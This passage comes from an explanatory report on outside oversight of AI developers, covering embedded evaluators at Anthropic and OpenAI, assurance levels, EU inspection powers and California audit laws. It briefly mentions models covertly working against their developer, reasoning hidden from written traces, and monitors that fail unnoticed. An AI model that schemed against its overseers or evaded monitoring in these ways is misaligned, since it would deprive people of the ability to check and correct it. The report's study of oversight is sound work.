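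Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the hidden text. If METR says that a deleted passage would have made the risk look worse, readers know not to rely on the remaining text.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is building three tiers of access:

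- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute.
- The top tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

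The terms of publication seem to depend heavily on bargaining, because METR published under several different sets of terms within a few months. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's whole post about GPT-5.6 Sol. During the July visit, OpenAI could make redactions that the researchers were not free to disclose. For the Hugging Face report, the investigators could say whether OpenAI had made important deletions that the text did not acknowledge. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, both companies had sought significant control over publication, and Anthropic became more open as talks went on.

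### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other evaluators. Transluce is a research lab that studies how to evaluate AI systems, and Goodfire makes tools for examining a model's internal activity.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests miss? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | What do model internals reveal during training, and how can OpenAI correct it? |
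| Duration | four months, with a team of six | not given | six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | not given |
| Access | selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records | checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that one run | selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents | "deep access" to internal models and systems |
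| Who chooses staff to interview | OpenAI approves a list; Apollo can ask for additions | not given | OpenAI approves them | not given |
| Publication | two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | not given | no public results about models used only inside OpenAI | some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish what it hears in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo could check the monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against the publication of rumors, and a reported refusal would still warn readers,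 but only if employees are willing to talk to Apollo.

OpenAI says it wants its embedded assessments to give the public a clearer view of how AI companies manage risk and to find failures it had not anticipated. It also said in its announcement that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover interviews, publication, secure on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

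### Does this meet the pledge?

Critics replied that no employee works under such conditions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to one another. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may well deter employees who have complaints about OpenAI.

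Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all closely involved with the Hugging Face report, also saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise. thezvi says OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information in an outside safety collaboration, and suggests that the dismissals could discourage others from talking. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company.

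An audit can miss serious faults if the evaluator may interview only people on a list approved by the company. Suppose 200 people work on a training run and ten of them know about a serious fault. An evaluator who interviews 15 of the 200 at random has a 55% chance of interviewing at least one of the ten. If the company's list leaves those ten out, the chance is zero, even if the evaluator interviews everybody on it. This can happen without bad faith, because managers naturally suggest the people who are best at explaining things.

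OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right on the narrow question, because these are short projects with agreed topics, and an employee studying the same topics would not need permission to ask a colleague about them. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, goes further in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and doubts that the assessments are independent at all. That seems too strong for Apollo, which can publish unfavourable findings and list the questions it was unable to assess. The criticism fits Goodfire's project better, which thezvi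 compares to contract work. thezvi also reports that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

All four projects study models, training or tests. A larger gap is that none examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. thezvi regards checking this as the primary job of an embedded evaluator.

METR's October proposal for alignment assessments describes a wide survey of how a developer's models misbehave, focused on the worst plausible outcomes. Evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that its agreement with METR was less expansive. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run and repeats its searches as it learns more, but it cannot investigate behaviour that arose in a different run.

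METR also proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Anthropic's published terms come close to this. Its terms for Apollo best meet the proposal on openness, because they let Apollo describe what it could not see.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Miles Brundage and colleagues had published a paper in January with a scale for comparing such arrangements. The scale's four AI Assurance Levels differ in how much the auditor can see, how long the audit lasts and how far it allows for the possibility that the company is lying. Brundage formerly led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. The paper has 47 co-authors, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

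Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. Level 2 is more demanding, but neither level protects much against fraud. Level 3 requires more protection against deliberate deception. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and it adds regular unannounced inspections.

METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol probably belongs at level 1, since it covered one system through an API and relied on OpenAI's answers about the rest. OpenAI's November agreements look like level 1 or 2. Apollo's access to training data and monitoring records favours level 2, but the approved list of interviewees favours level 1 because using it means trusting the company to be honest about who knows what.

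METR's assurance level at Anthropic is harder to judge. Its access would suit level 2 and perhaps parts of level 3, but the level also depends on what METR manages to verify, and the published terms describe only what it may see. Six people who mostly read what staff send them would provide little protection against deception, but they could provide much more if they regularly compared Anthropic's statements with raw records. Neither company's arrangement is near level 4, since the evaluators are there by invitation.

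### Secrets, goodwill and too few people

Companies worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to a rival. Embedding evaluators can reduce this risk because they work on the company's machines and take no data away. GovAI counts stronger security among the advantages of embedding. The evaluators' own computers are more vulnerable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

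Even with security controls, companies and evaluators still have to decide what to do when a secret is itself evidence of risk. For example, Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, anyone who relied on the written reasoning to judge safety would need to know. As a compromise, the company could let a single evaluator inspect the design and report only whether it changes the evaluation's conclusions.

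A more serious objection is that evaluators depend on the company, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decide not to invite them again. METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that a survey of staff who used the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its deepest access despite this public criticism. But outsiders can't tell whether other evaluators softened their reports to get invited.

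The evaluators' bargaining position seems weak even when they agree on what they want. Three leaders of Transluce signed the September letter in a personal capacity, which called for evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees. In November, Transluce accepted a six-week project for which OpenAI approved the models, documents and interviewees. That may have been sensible, since refusing would have left it with no access.

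Funding from sources other than the AI companies helps evaluators stay independent. METR reported commitments of about $71 million over six months, and Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no shares in the company and take no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned evaluators to companies, as the central scheme did in the Gujarat trial, they would not get more work by pleasing a client.

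Evaluators may also come to see things as the company does, without any pressure from it. People who work alongside engineers for a year will probably find the engineers' explanations more convincing than a stranger would. Rotating evaluators is the usual remedy, but it takes time because each newcomer has to learn the company's systems. Rotation is also not enough by itself, since Gujarat's old scheme required it and still produced false figures. The September letter suggests having several evaluators inside each company and letting them publish their disagreements. A second team could also re-examine a random sample of the first team's conclusions.

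Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that big banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and procedures that have been examined for decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork.

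Six people can't read everything, but they don't have to if they sample well. At ten incident reports a day each, they could read 300 in a working week. If they drew those reports at random and found none that Anthropic had mishandled, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on the share of mishandled reports. The sample would not cover incidents that nobody reported, so some of the team would also have to search the raw logs. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the shortage of evaluators will get worse as more companies let them in.

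### What an embedded team can still keep secret

A company knows when an evaluation team is embedded in it, but the team can still keep its next checks secret if it chooses its own samples, interviewees and dates.

Suppose a company's agent monitoring fails on 20 of the 250 working days in a year. An evaluator who tests it on 12 days drawn at random has a 64% chance of testing on at least one of those 20 days. If the company sets the dates, or learns them a few days ahead, the chance could fall to zero. The evaluator should therefore draw the dates privately and start each test without telling the team that runs the monitoring. A senior manager may need to know about the test, though not its date, so that nobody mistakes it for a real attack.

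Who chooses the samples matters as much. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for the Hugging Face investigators left out most of the activity. An evaluator with direct access to the records can pick entries at random, including old ones that staff wrote before they knew anybody would read them. The equivalent for interviews is to pick names from the full staff list and set aside some time when anyone can drop in unannounced. Apollo's terms at OpenAI rule out private conversations with drop-ins who are not on the list, whereas METR's terms at Anthropic seem to allow them.

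When evaluators work on company hardware, the company can in principle see every search they run and so learn what interests them, a problem similar to the one with Meta's Ad Library. If an evaluator searches for an engineer's name, that engineer's manager might know by the next day. Evaluators could copy a large block of records to a protected area on site and search it there, or hide the important searches among random ones. The company could also agree to let only a small security team see the evaluators' activity, and only to investigate a suspected leak.

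Staff can also move awkward discussions to a channel that the evaluators can't read, or keep them on Slack if the evaluators never had access to it. An embedded evaluator who suspects this can ask for access and report publicly if the company refuses, but can't read the channel without the company's consent.

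## Legal powers to inspect without notice

Unlike an embedded evaluator, an inspector with a legal right of entry may not need the company's consent. European Union law allows officials to inspect AI companies without warning and to test AI products under a false name. California was the first American state to regulate AI auditors. It has set rules for who may conduct certain audits, but it does not require any company to have one.

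### What a European inspector may do

In the EU, the power to inspect without notice comes from Regulation 2019/1020, a law written for ordinary products such as toys and machines. National bodies called market surveillance authorities check these products. Under Article 14, they must be able to carry out "unannounced on-site inspections" and acquire samples "under a cover identity" (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024). They must also be able to enter business premises, demand documents and data, and reverse-engineer products.

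The EU's AI Act extends these powers to AI systems. According to the official text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 74* page, every reference to a product in the older law now includes them, and authorities may carry out both surprise inspections and undercover purchases remotely. For a chatbot, an undercover purchase would presumably mean opening an account under an invented name. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had no legal power to do this, opened accounts for its fictional 13-year-olds.

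Inspectors can ask for more when the Act classes a system as high-risk, as it does with many systems that help decide who receives public benefits. Providers must then give them full access to the documentation and the training and test data. Inspectors can demand the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other checks have proved insufficient. Article 74 does not mention a model's weights, so companies may dispute whether "source code" includes them.

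For the best-known chatbots, the inspector will usually be the AI Office, part of the European Commission. An amending law of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. If the housing office's supplier built its assistant on another company's model, a national authority would normally be responsible.

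The AI Office has all the Article 14 powers. It must inform the national authority before an inspection, but it need not tell the company the purpose until the inspection takes place. Its officials may copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files. It can also order a company to retain data, after which removing or changing entries in the company's complaint log would be an offence under the Act. The AI Office must notify a company when it opens a formal investigation, but it can inspect before then, and probably should if it wants the inspection to be a surprise.

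The right of entry covers only premises in the European Union. An American developer may have little there beyond sales and policy staff, while its engineers and computers are in California. Remote inspection could help, but an inspector who needs access to internal systems has to ask the company for a connection, which warns it of the inspection.

A company that refuses an inspection risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day. The AI Office can also ask for police help. Requests for information are weaker, because a company may ignore a "simple request" and has to answer only a formal decision, though it can be fined for a misleading answer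 to either.

The Commission is less able to surprise a provider when it examines a general-purpose model, one that can serve many different products. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate such a model and demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. But it has to send the provider a request with reasons and a deadline, so the provider knows about the evaluation before it begins.

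Article 69 of the Digital Services Act lets officials inspect very large platforms such as Facebook, examine their records and require them to explain their algorithms. Such an inspection might have uncovered Meta's internal documents about its Ad Library.

Article 60 of the AI Act also provides for unannounced inspections, remote or on site, when a company tests a high-risk system in real conditions before launch. The July amendments added Article 60a, which lets member states allow similar trials of AI in products such as cars, aircraft and machinery. Member states that do so must apply the same inspection rules.

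### Powers that arrived before the rules

The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026 (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*), but the July amendments postponed most requirements for high-risk systems. Inspectors therefore gained their powers more than a year before many of the rules they will enforce take effect.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 |
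| Inspection powers in Articles 60, 74, 75a (the AI Office) and 92 | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for listed uses, such as decisions on public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The postponed requirements include keeping logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires providers to keep those records for at least six months. Until these requirements apply, an inspector who arrives without notice may find that the provider never made any records and that the AI Act did not require it to.

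The housing office could wait even longer. Its grant system would probably count as high-risk, because it helps a public body decide who gets financial support. But if the supplier put the system on the market before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the deadline is 2 August 2030, the date for older systems intended for public authorities.

The official reasons for the delay, given in Recital 40 of the amending law (on EUR-Lex), are that technical standards were late and that countries were late in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Until a country appoints inspectors, a power of entry is of little use there.

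### California's rules for auditors

AB 1405 and SB 813, which California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate AI auditors more than the companies they audit. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Neither law requires a developer to have such an audit.

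AB 1405 bars auditors from jobs where a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and each report must describe the audit's limitations. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration. A covert test such as *Fake Friend* probably falls outside the law, because it examines a product's answers rather than a company's internal controls.

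SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which must demonstrate their expertise to a state agency. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, the fact that it was audited under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies a reason to buy an audit, but also to choose an auditor who is likely to be lenient.

The company still chooses and pays its evaluator. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments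 pool money to pay evaluators. AB 1405's independence rules seem not to solve this problem, since they evidently allow the audited company to pay the fee. The safeguards in Gujarat's old scheme also failed to stop false reporting.

On 18 September, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward some of the deadlines. It gave the agency until 16 November to submit recommendations, developed with national experts, on four subjects:

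- placing verification organizations inside the leading AI companies
- independent checks of those companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, verified by the government
- wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model

Recommendations do not create a right of entry, so the state would presumably need further rules before an auditor could enter a company that objected. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and does not give officials that right either.

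| | EU national authority | EU AI Office | Covered audit in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector or auditor | the authority | the AI Office, which may appoint outside experts | the company |
| Who pays | the state, which may recover its costs if the company broke the rules | the AI Office, on the same terms | the company |
| Is notice necessary? | no | no, unless a formal investigation is opening | yes in practice, since the company hires the auditor |
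| Records | documents and data; for high-risk systems also training data and, as a last resort, source code | the same, plus access to the system and explanations of it | whatever the company agrees to provide |
| If the company refuses | penalties under national law | fines, daily penalties, police help | no penalty under these laws |

### When hiding pays

An inspection power deters a company only if the company expects hiding to cost more than it gains. Suppose that a company gains G by hiding a fault. An inspector visits with probability p, the visit uncovers the fault with probability d, and the fine is F. On average, hiding costs the company p × d × F in fines, so it does not pay if

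p × d × F > G

A 3% fine would be €300 million for a hypothetical AI company with a turnover of €10 billion. If hiding a fault is worth €20 million to the company and an inspection has a 50% chance of finding it, the probability of an inspection, p, must exceed 20 / (0.5 × 300), or about 13%, for the expected fine to outweigh the gain. If these are yearly figures, one inspection every seven years on average would be enough, provided that the company can't predict the year.

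Notice can weaken the deterrent by lowering d. Suppose a week's warning lets the company hide the fault so well that inspectors find it only 5% of the time. Even with an inspection every year, the expected fine is then €15 million, less than the company gains. Poorly trained inspectors also lower d. If they find the fault 10% of the time, p has to exceed 67% for the expected fine to outweigh the gain.

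The company must also expect to pay the fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that 1.3% of investigations by EU data protection authorities led to fines between 2018 and 2023. Many of the others may have found nothing wrong. But if the company in the example expects to pay the full €300 million only one time in ten when inspectors catch it, and nothing otherwise, no rate of inspection is high enough to deter it.

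By this calculation, small firms are harder to deter. The AI Act caps their fines at the lower of 3% of turnover and €15 million, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million faces at most €600,000. If the firm gains €100,000 by hiding a fault and d is 50%, p must exceed 33% to deter it. Authorities would have to visit small firms more often than large ones, or rely more on undercover tests, which disrupt a firm's work much less.

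The formula leaves out a company's potential losses other than the fine, such as the year's sales Volkswagen had at stake. A company that fears a ban or a scandal may need fewer inspections than these figures suggest.

### Publish the odds and hide the dates

It may seem that an inspector should reveal as little as possible, but Lin and colleagues argue for more openness. They use game theory to study audits of machine unlearning, the removal of people's data from a model that has already learned from it. The company decides how thoroughly to remove the data, and the auditor decides how many tests to run. If m is the number of tests and ε measures how much influence of the data the company leaves in the model, the auditor detects the violation with probability

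1 − e^(−mε)

With five tests, the chance is 39% if ε is 0.1 and 92% if ε is 0.5. The company would like a high ε, because thorough removal makes the model less accurate, but a high ε is easier to detect.

If the auditor keeps the number of tests, m, secret, adding tests can't make the company more careful, because the company can only adjust to an m it knows about. Lin and colleagues prove that the auditor always does better by announcing m. This makes sense, because the auditor could announce the number it would have chosen in secret, and it may find a better one.

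"Better" here means better for an auditor that values income from fines as well as compliance. If the auditor cares enough about income and costs, it will announce fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company will then remove the data less thoroughly. A regulator that cares mainly about people's privacy might not consider that an improvement.

The auditor in Lin and colleagues' model announces only how many tests it will run. The model contains no dates, so the result gives no reason to tell a company when inspectors will arrive, although Lin and colleagues present it as a challenge to unannounced inspections.

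The simple deterrence condition is limited because it assumes that a company either hides a fault or doesn't. In their model, a company can choose how far to comply, and each increase in the fine improves compliance by less than the one before. Most of the improvement in their simulations came from quite small fines. The simulations used an AI model with only 7,850 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, so the numbers may not apply to a large commercial system.

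*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows the value of secret dates more clearly, using a simulation. A company files 12 reports, one every six months, and an auditor checks four of them against the true figures. The company tells the truth in the reports it expects the auditor to check and overstates its results by five percentage points in the rest. When the company knew the dates in advance, the auditor never caught it, even if the dates had been picked at random.

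When the auditor kept the random dates private, it caught the company in all 30 runs, whether the company overstated every report or guessed four dates and told the truth only on those. Guessing was almost certain to fail because all four guesses had to be right and there are 495 ways to pick four reports out of 12.

Burnat and Davidson did not test a more cautious company. Such a company would have a two in three chance of escaping detection if it overstated only one report, or a 42% chance if it overstated two. But it would gain much less, so secret dates would still limit the damage.

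Secret dates don't prevent a company from exploiting the auditor's allowance for chance. In the simulation, the auditor accepts any gap between the reported and true rates up to

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

where r is the reported rate and n is the number of cases behind it. If r is 50%, the allowance is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 9.8 points for 100. A company can therefore overstate its results by five points if it reports on 100 cases instead of 1,000. None of the fixed schedules caught this. An auditor that also flagged every report with fewer than 500 cases caught it at the first check, but that rule would flag an honest company with few customers too.

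The simulated auditor always knows the true figure, which real auditors rarely do, and the company's behaviour is invented. Still, a regulator can combine the two studies' findings. It can announce that it will check a third of all reports, and how large the fines will be, so that companies can work out that they would lose more than they gain by hiding information. It should keep the dates of the checks secret and decide in advance how much evidence each report must contain.

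### The case against surprise inspections

An inspector who copies source code or training data takes away the material that a rival or a hostile government would most like to steal. Article 17 of Regulation 2019/1020 requires authorities to respect commercial secrecy, and the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. These rules bind officials but don't protect the copies from burglars or hackers. Inspectors can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material on site, as embedded evaluators do. Unannounced inspections also create a risk that impostors will get in, so companies have to check that unexpected visitors really are inspectors.

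Companies can also object that a surprise inspection leaves them no time to get legal advice or challenge the inspection. Regulation 2019/1020 requires authorities to act proportionately, and member states may require them to apply to a court first. Article 18 normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority takes a measure against it, such as ordering a recall. That safeguard can hardly apply to the inspection itself, because the company would then know about it in advance.

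When the AI Office needs a national court's permission to enter, the judge may check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive but not whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. This narrow national review makes it harder for a company to delay an inspection until the evidence has gone, but a company that suspects political motives may find it inadequate, since a ruling months later would not undo the search.

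Inspections burden small firms most. A large developer has lawyers and compliance staff to deal with inspectors, while a supplier with a dozen employees might have to stop work for the day. Authorities may recover their costs only in cases of non-compliance, so a compliant firm isn't charged for the inspection but can still lose a day's work. An authority could start with an undercover test and visit only the firms that do badly, but it would then miss problems that don't show in a product's answers.

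Legal duties may also make companies less cooperative. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to bring about deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing their models just for show. Both may be right, because a company that has decided to hide something won't cooperate anyway, and an inspector can't force a willing company to be enthusiastic.

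The most practical objection is that many inspectors may lack the skills to use these powers. Guidelines by O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety among the subjects on which a proper evaluation may need experts. A surprise visit is especially demanding because the inspector must know which logs to ask for before anyone has time to alter them. The AI Office can appoint outside experts, but they may well come from the few organisations that already work with AI companies, so the Office would have to check them for conflicts of interest before telling them the date of the visit.
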